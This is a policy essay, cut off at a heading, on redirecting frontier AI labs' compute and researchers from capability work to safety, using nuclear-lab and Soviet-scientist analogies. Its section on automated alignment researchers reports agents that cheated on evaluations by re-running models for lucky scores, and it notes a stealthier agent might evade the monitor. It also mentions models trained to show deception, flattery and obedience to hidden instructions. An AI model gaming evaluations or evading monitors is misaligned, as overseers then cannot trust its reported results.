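The simplest test of whether research counts as capability work is the researchers' stated purpose. Anthropic's 14-day wait uses this test, since it covers only research meant to improve the next generation of models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A purpose test takes little effort and can be applied before a project starts, but researchers who want computing power can often describe their project as safety work.

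A second test measures the effect on general benchmarks. The developer trains one copy of a model with a new method and one without it, then compares them on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The project passes if safety improves and the general scores stay within measurement error. This test is harder to game, but it gives a result only after the experiment, and it misses discoveries that increase capability years later.

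The third test is whether a project trains or uses a model more capable than those that existed when the redirection began. Inspectors could check this from computing records without judging anyone's motives. But some safety problems may appear only in the newest models, and a strict version of the test would stop researchers from studying them.

| Work | Stated purpose | General benchmarks | New large model? | Reasonable verdict |
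|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Safety | Usually unchanged | Studies one, but need not train one | Redirected, if the findings stay out of new designs |
| Faster inference | Lower costs | Unchanged for each answer | No | Capability work, if researchers use the savings |
| A model built only for biology | Science | Unchanged | Trains one, sometimes a large one | Applied work that needs its own safety review |
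| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Safety and better products | Often higher where people judge the answers | No | Usually capability work |

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seldom changes a benchmark score directly, but it can help people design better models. For example, when Fu and colleagues developed an alternative to the transformer in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), they used test tasks based on interpretability research into how transformers copy earlier patterns.

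Faster inference speeds up reinforcement learning, so it can add to capability even though it leaves each answer unchanged. If generating attempts takes 80% of a training run's time, doubling the speed of inference reduces that part to 40% and the whole run to 60% of its former length. The same chips can then do two-thirds more training in the same time.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, is a model trained on DNA instead of text. It has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so its training took about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about twice the limit in the MIRI draft, though the draft allows medical exceptions. Evo 2 cannot write software or plan a cyberattack, but it could still be dangerous, so its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants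 from its training data. Separating general capability research from other research therefore does not separate dangerous research from safe research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that relies on people's scores, began largely as alignment research, but it also made models much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method.

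### Safety scores that rise with capability

People prefer competent answers, so a benchmark based on their preferences may mostly measure competence. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this problem is among safety benchmarks. They first combined models' results on 12 general benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighting that best captures the differences between models. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in those results. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

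For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high adds little to what a general test already shows.

Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, and averaged 67.5% for ordinary capability benchmarks. The alignment scores therefore behaved much like additional capability scores. Their correlations with training computation were almost the same as those with capability, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot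 Arena. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report its higher score as progress on safety.

The study compares finished models made in many different ways, so it shows that some benchmarks are poor evidence of safety progress, but not that a given project improved capability. A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important. But Ren and colleagues found that researchers had trouble predicting which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, which is a good reason to measure the effect of redirected work instead of trusting its description.

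### Where the research could go

The most common proposal is to move resources to alignment and security. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. For the imagined laboratory that uses 70 of its 100 units of computing power for research, a third would be about 23 units. Alignment and security work needs access to strong models and people who understand them. Every leading developer already does some, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to it.

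Security is the part least likely to include disguised capability work, since repairing a server does not make a model more capable. Mathur reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company used AI to find them, so even this work benefits from capable models.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping developers from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and having them build narrower, controllable tools for science and medicine instead. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a successful example of such a tool. It trained on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it depended on some 170,000 protein structures that biologists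 had worked out over five decades. Few fields have comparable data, and frontier developers cannot produce it with their spare chips. A shift to narrow scientific tools would need laboratories and experimental scientists as much as computing power.

Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants a general AI system that has no goals. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, though other reports give $30 million. The system, called "Scientist AI", would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain the evidence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main design choices. Training separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system can explain human writing without adopting the writers' aims.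 Training also never rewards an answer for its effects in the world, which removes an incentive to manipulate people.

LawZero published a mathematical argument in July 2026 that, under stated conditions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to give coordinated dishonest answers over a long period, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. People could still misuse an honest predictor. Someone could ask which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and ask again, which amounts to an agent. LawZero would put actions in separate code with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, but anyone with a copy of the weights could remove the guardrail.

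The system could also act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio thinks it must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, and that he hopes his early work will persuade donors, governments or laboratories to pay for training at frontier scale. If trained at that scale, Scientist AI would pass the test of purpose but fail the other two, because it would be a new large model with strong general abilities. In September 2026 Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Together, these sums are well under a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

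Other proposals would move frontier research into a public international laboratory, often modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed a single body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. The leading states would have to agree to the plan and supply their computing power, and the body would need very good security. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and avoid military work, but a laboratory holding dangerous model weights could not safely be so open.

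No such laboratory exists, and not all governments that like the comparison with CERN want a halt. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the comparison in 2024 for a plan to pool European research and make Europe more competitive in AI. In 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a world institution, independent of the AI companies, that would oversee the industry rather than build models.

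### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known commitment to redirect computing power to safety research produced very little. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work who said the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's mid-quarter requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

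The wording also made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% at first and most of the total in the last year. All three readings start from the computing power that OpenAI had in July 2023, and its capacity then roughly tripled each year until 2025. If the tripling lasted four years, the team's share of OpenAI's current computing power would have been:

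| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of it every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2% of it for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Only the last reading fits the reported 1–2%. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise on the most generous reading, safety work would have had under 1% of the company's computing power by the fourth year.

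In 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, replied that the company would still devote 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). NDTV reported that Sam Altman described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". Under that description OpenAI could count the testing and filtering that any commercial model needs towards the 20%. By then people who might have used the computing power were also leaving, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the staff working on the safety of future, more general systems from about 30 to about 16.

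A better-designed promise would commit a stated share of all the computing power in use each quarter to safety work, define what qualifies, and let an evaluator such as METR read the allocation records, so that outsiders could check whether it was kept.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Jan Hendrik Kirchner was among the researchers who left OpenAI. In August 2026 he and two colleagues published a study, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which suggests that redirected computing power can produce safety results quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, the process went as follows:

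1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and rejected it if general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following had clearly worsened.
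6. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. A model that answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 91% afterwards, for example, would have closed 85% of its gap to 100% (0.51 / 0.60). The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once because the final score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no gain.

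The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

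These gains seem largely separate from general capability, unlike the scores that Ren and colleagues criticised. Knowledge scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores for seven. Instruction-following got worse with all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost capability could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

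Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working on each of ten faults for the full 48 hours would cost at most $9,600, plus the chips for training. The work was therefore limited less by computing power than by the supply of benchmarks that people had already built and checked, and nobody has a good benchmark for a fault that has not yet appeared. A developer that moved 30 units of computing power to this work might soon run out of well-defined problems.

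In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

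Good audit scores are weak evidence. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. A lab could also easily return the same equipment to capability work. If the evaluator scored programming skill instead of honesty, the agents would search for ways to make a more capable model.

### The American nuclear laboratories after 1992

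The United States redirected a large nuclear weapons research programme without breaking it up. It carried out its last nuclear test explosion on 23 September 1992, after more than a thousand. Days later Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended. In 1993 Congress ordered a stockpile stewardship programme to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without explosive tests.

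The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, stayed open. After some cuts at the end of the Cold War, the Department of Energy planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the new mission. Critics pointed out that this was more, after inflation, than average annual spending on comparable work during the Cold War. The money also had a political purpose. The laboratories' directors advised the president on whether the arsenal was reliable, and a test ban would have had little chance in the Senate if they opposed it. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

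Weapons scientists now took old warheads apart to look for ageing, carried out small experiments that stopped short of a chain reaction, and simulated explosions. In 1996 their new supercomputer became the first to perform a trillion operations a second. El Capitan, which Livermore uses for the same mission, is more than a million times faster. The laboratories learned a great deal about the weapons they already had, and in 2006 they concluded that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 years, which weakened the case for making replacements.

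Redirection ended American explosive testing for decades. It also ended the development of radically new designs, because nobody could certify them from simulations alone. But it preserved nearly everything needed to start again. A presidential directive of 1993 required the government to be able to resume testing within two to three years. Engineers also kept changing weapons within these limits. In 1997 the United States deployed the B61-11, an existing bomb in a hardened case that could penetrate the ground. Work on a new submarine warhead, the W93, began in the early 2020s, and officials plan to certify it without an explosive test.

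An AI developer that kept its staff and chips for safety research would probably retain at least as much capability as a nuclear weapons laboratory does under a test ban. Small training runs help researchers predict how a large one will perform, much as simulations help weapons designers, so a redirected laboratory could become better prepared to build the next frontier model. A ban on large training runs would also be harder for outsiders to check than a nuclear test ban, because training runs produce no signal equivalent to the seismic waves that reveal a nuclear explosion from another continent.

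The American programme also lost some knowledge unintentionally. In the 2000s, engineers refurbishing the W76 warhead needed a classified material known as Fogbank. The government had last made it in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. According to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

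## What happens to the researchers

The engineers who knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in US nuclear warheads, retired, and their knowledge went with them. People leaving a halted AI programme would mostly be mid-career and could take what they know to another employer within weeks. Whoever orders a halt has to give them other work or stop them from doing the same work elsewhere.

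### How many people, and what holds them

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Anthropic's September headcount and OpenAI's target add up to 13,300 people. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives the two companies' combined headcount in 2023 as 1,070.

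These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and neither company publishes a count of its researchers. Epoch AI cautions that the total staff numbers can themselves be months out of date when published. In their technical reports, DeepSeek credited about 200 people with its V3 model and Meta credited more than 500 with Llama 3. If between a fifth and a third of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work on making models better, that is roughly 2,700 to 4,400 people. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers might bring the world total to about 10,000. A much smaller number, probably in the hundreds, could lead a frontier training run from start to finish. These estimates are all rough guesses.

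Shares tie many of these people to their employers. At the end of June, holders of Anthropic's stock options could have made a paper profit of $98.2 billion by exercising them. Of that, $50.1 billion had vested, and employees usually have to stay to receive the rest. The remaining $48.1 billion averages about $9 million per current employee, though the filing does not show how evenly it is spread.

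A halt would probably lower the share price without weakening this tie much. The average option lets its holder buy a share for $2.89. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the share price assumed in the prospectus as $74, which makes the option worth $71.11. If a halt cut that price in half, the option would still be worth $34.11.

Money also draws people away. Fortune (2026) reported that elite researchers were moving quickly between rival laboratories for higher pay, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining them while Google DeepMind was losing them. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information (2026).

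Some researchers choose an employer for its beliefs. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). People who joined a company because they thought it was the careful one may accept a transfer to safety work more readily than a closure that leaves frontier development to others.

Researchers also depend on their employers for computing power. Testing an idea at frontier scale takes thousands of chips, which few employers have. A government that controls those chips already controls much of what a departing researcher could do.

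### Ways to keep people, and ways to keep them out

Retention pay is the least coercive way to move researchers into other work. Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work are a version of it, assuming the staff keep their salaries and shares. After a wider halt, a government could fund similar transfers. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. Voters might well object to paying rich people that much to change jobs.

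Public research posts are cheaper to fund but pay far less. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025. The safety field is also small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that its workforce might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A few hundred specialists would struggle to find useful work for thousands of newcomers.

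An employer can also pay departing researchers to wait before joining a competitor. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months and keeps paying them during that time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the techniques a researcher knew before a twelve-month wait will need three times as much computation as current ones to get the same result.

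DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts enforce reasonable non-competes. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 it has also let employees sue a company that tries to enforce one signed in another state. A Californian developer can therefore pay researchers to stay but cannot stop those who leave from joining a rival immediately. Congress could override the state's rule as part of a halt, but that would take away a freedom researchers had when they accepted their jobs.

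Trade-secret law does apply in California, but it protects specific information, such as code or training settings, and leaves people free to use their general skill. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court cannot keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a crime that carries up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. Prosecutors had the copied files as evidence, but they would have no such evidence against a researcher who simply remembered which experiments had failed. A developer that has closed for good also has little reason to sue, so the government might have to take over its claims.

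American visa rules could make a halt more dangerous. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Mass dismissals could send home some of the researchers the American government would least like to lose. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1992 by offering up to 750 immigrant visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union without requiring a job offer.

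The harshest measure is the Sanders–Casar bill's ten-year industry ban. The Standard describes it as a penalty for breaches, so it would not affect a researcher whose project simply closed. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, compares the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Banned researchers could no longer lawfully use their expertise in America, perhaps even for safety research, which would give some of them a strong reason to go abroad.

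| Lever | Whom it protects | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retention pay | Researchers, and a public that fears their departure | Shareholders or taxpayers |
| Public research posts | Researchers who would otherwise have no work | Taxpayers, and researchers who take a pay cut |
| Paid non-compete | The former employer | The employer, and researchers who lose a year of their careers |
| Unpaid non-compete | The former employer | Researchers, who lose their income without having done anything wrong |
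| Trade-secret law | Whoever owns the secrets | Thieves, and honest leavers who have to defend a lawsuit |
| Longer stays for visa holders | Foreign researchers | American job-seekers, who face more competition |
| Ban on working in AI | The public, if offenders would repeat the offence | Offenders, including any who could have done useful safety work |

### The Soviet weapons scientists

The main fear about displaced experts is that they will take their work to a less careful company or government. Western governments had the same fear about Soviet weapons scientists after 1991. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% in three years, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, and many weapons scientists could not support their families.

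In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it gave tax-free grants to former weapons scientists who proposed civilian research. By 2012 it had spent over $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. That is about $11,600 per participant. The main Russian recipients of American biotechnology grants were former institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation.

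Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, put the number of former weapons scientists at more than 30,000, so many of the other participants probably had no weapons background. A parallel programme at the US Department of Energy had the same problem. The department claimed to have engaged over 16,770 scientists, but when the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined projects involving about 6,450 of them, more than half did not claim any weapons experience. The House Committee on Homeland Security added that institutes had used the money to recruit and keep younger scientists, which may have prolonged the danger. The GAO called for proper background checks and a clear exit strategy, and by 2008 the department's intelligence office was reviewing participant lists.

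Schweitzer had expected the ISTC to last ten years. By 2006 Russian officials were saying it had done its job, and they disliked having a foreign programme so deep inside their security establishment. Oil money had also revived the Russian economy. President Medvedev announced the withdrawal in 2010, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015, by which time the secretariat had moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

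Nobody has a full count of the former Soviet scientists who helped other countries build weapons. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists emigrated, but he did not know how many had gone to countries of concern. It also describes a former director at a Biopreparat institute who, desperate for work in 1992, offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

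Scientists could also pass on knowledge without emigrating. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). Inspectors later suspected Vyacheslav Danilenko, a veteran of a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, of helping Iran, though he denied it (The Diplomat, 2011). A low rate of defection is only partly reassuring, because one or two people can do great damage, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed the design of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

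### What the grants achieved

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether the grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, and asked whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About a fifth said they would. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Grants from Russian sources made no difference, according to the authors' conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

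If the Western grants caused the whole 13-point difference, and each cost the ISTC average of $11,600, they cost about $89,000 per scientist dissuaded ($11,600 / 0.13), which would be very cheap for a nonproliferation programme.

The grants' real effect is less certain. Scientists who won grants may have been more successful to begin with, and so less tempted to leave. Considering a job abroad is also a much smaller step than taking one, and the job might have been harmless. The nuclear ministry refused to let the survey team into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who mattered most. Scientists with weapons experience who did take part were no more or less willing to go than the others. The US State Department's ISTC programme paid for the study, so its authors had some reason to find that the grants worked.

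The difference between Western and Russian grants suggests that money was only part of the attraction. Western grants also brought foreign colleagues, and 61% of respondents said such grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. A small stipend would mean little to an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares, but interesting problems and enough computing power to work on them might be more persuasive.

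Mathematicians left a better record of where they went, because their papers give their addresses. Borjas and Doran used these addresses in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* to identify 12,224 Soviet mathematicians. Only 1,051, or 8.6%, emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. Before 1992, those who went to America had published on average ten more papers each than those who stayed, and had received 66 more citations. If the same share of some 10,000 frontier AI researchers moved abroad after a halt, about 860 people would leave, possibly including many of the best.

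The émigrés did not greatly increase the total amount of mathematics. Americans who worked on the same subjects published less, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The drop in their output roughly cancelled out what the émigrés produced in America. Borjas and Doran point to the limited number of university posts and the limited attention of readers as causes.

Chips could impose a similar limit in AI. If a foreign laboratory hires ten researchers from San Francisco but has no spare computing power, it has to take their share from its other researchers' experiments. But American mathematics was already strong when the émigrés arrived. A laboratory well behind the frontier could gain much more from one person who knows which methods work, since that knowledge would make all its chips more productive.

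### A conversion plan from the shop floor

Employees sometimes try to redirect a company themselves. Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, employed about 18,000 people in the early 1970s, and roughly half its work was military. Its shop stewards, its workplace union representatives, expected large job cuts and formed a joint committee. In 1974 the industry secretary, Tony Benn, encouraged them to draw up their own plan.

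The committee wrote to 180 outside experts and institutions but got few useful replies. It then asked the company's workers what they could make with their existing skills and machines. The resulting Lucas Plan of January 1976 proposed about 150 products, including kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, hybrid engines and a bus that could run on roads and rails.

Management rejected the plan within months. It wanted to stay in the markets it knew and argued that aircraft, including military ones, were already socially useful (Wainwright and Elliott, *The Lucas Plan*, 1982). It also refused to negotiate with the committee, which had no formal standing in the company. Accepting the plan would have given employees a say in what Lucas made, and management regarded that decision as its own. The Labour government and the national unions gave the stewards little practical help. The stewards'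 campaign probably saved some jobs for a time, but Lucas never adopted the plan, and heat pumps and hybrid engines later became large industries elsewhere.

AI researchers have much more bargaining power than the Lucas workers had. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. But they were defending a growing company whose shares they were about to sell at a high price. Giving up frontier training would put that wealth at risk. At Anthropic, such a plan would also need the support of the founders, whose voting control gives them the same final say that management had at Lucas.

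### When AI does the research

Moving people out of capability work used to reduce it dependably, but that is less certain now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. Anthropic's prospectus states that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Mint reports that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

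These figures measure quantity, and they come from a prospectus, which is partly a sales document. An engineer with an agent may produce long programs where a person would have written a few lines, or run many experiments that lead nowhere. METR's review found that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before, so something other than writing code must be limiting progress.

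OpenAI's claims are harder to quantify. In February 2026 it called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to debug its training and analyse test results. The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher in July rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research. This is one employee's opinion, and interns seldom decide what a laboratory should try next.

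The effect of moving researchers depends on whether people or chips are in shorter supply. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 5,000 experiments a month, and each researcher can plan and interpret five a month alone, or 15 with the help of agents.

| Researchers left on capability work | Experiments a month without agents | Experiments a month with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
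| 900 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

Moving 100 people cuts the number of experiments by a tenth if the laboratory has no agents, but with agents it could move 600 and still use all its chips. Anthropic's shortage of chips suggests it may be close to the second case. The staff it is now moving to safety work make up only about 2% of its workforce.

The table treats all experiments as equally useful, which they are not. If agents can do everything except choose the right question, the few people who are good at choosing become more important, and moving them could slow the work considerably. Suppose a project takes a month to plan and nine months to carry out. If agents cut the nine months to one, planning grows from a tenth of the time to half. Moving the best planners would then slow the work more than before, at least until models can plan as well as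 they do. This may be why the seniority of the people Anthropic moves matters more than their number.

Automation changes the risk from departing experts. Someone who leaves a frontier developer loses access to its internal models and chips, and may be much less productive elsewhere. The drop in productivity is smaller if the new employer can use an openly released model that is only a few months behind. As openly released models improve, a careless developer will also have less need to hire the expert.

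Anthropic expects to rely on this kind of automation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer with that plan could move hundreds of researchers to safety work and give their old tasks to agents. To reduce its capability programme, it would also have to limit the chips those agents use or keep its newest models out of capability research.

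## Cutting or shifting the money

Cutting funding would slow a capability programme even if AI agents did most of its research, because the agents would still need chips, which cost money. Governments have ended large technical projects by cutting their budgets, but those projects relied on public money. Frontier AI developers get nearly all their money from customers, technology companies, lenders and shareholders.

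### Who pays

Anthropic's revenue from customers now roughly covers its day-to-day operating costs. The company made its first operating profit in April to June 2026 but still had an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* notes that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue and that many customers can leave at any time.

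Large technology companies build most of the data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Some of them now spend more than their businesses bring in. Amazon's shortfall over twelve months was $42.4 billion, and Meta had its first shortfall in the third quarter, according to the German investors' analysis *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026).

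Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports bond sales by five large companies and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that their debt will grow by another $400 billion in 2027. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most or all of the debt. Hindustan Times described two such deals, worth $35 billion and $63 billion.

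Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public in November at $83. They reached $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and ended the month at $106.45. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), the company and its founders sold about 980 million shares to the public, and Google, Nvidia and five others bought a further $26 billion worth privately. Just under $2 billion went to the founders, so Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees. Shareholders who now want a slowdown can sell their shares, but that takes no cash from Anthropic, and they cannot outvote the founders.

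These figures are not equally reliable. A prospectus must contain audited accounts for full years, but part-year figures are normally unaudited. OpenAI has not published accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relies on a leaked copy of OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. Those accounts show costs of $34 billion, about 38% of which were covered by revenue. More recent OpenAI figures, such as those in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), come from unnamed people. The latest Anthropic sales figure below is from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

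| Item | Amount | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing, unaudited | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company's projection from recent sales | Khaleej Times |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited, but leaked | Cape Fear Advisors |
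| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | Press report | The Paypers |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts, with an analyst's total | Fitzgerald |
| Bonds sold by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, January to September 2026 | $218 billion | Press report | LaC News24 |

### What a government can withhold

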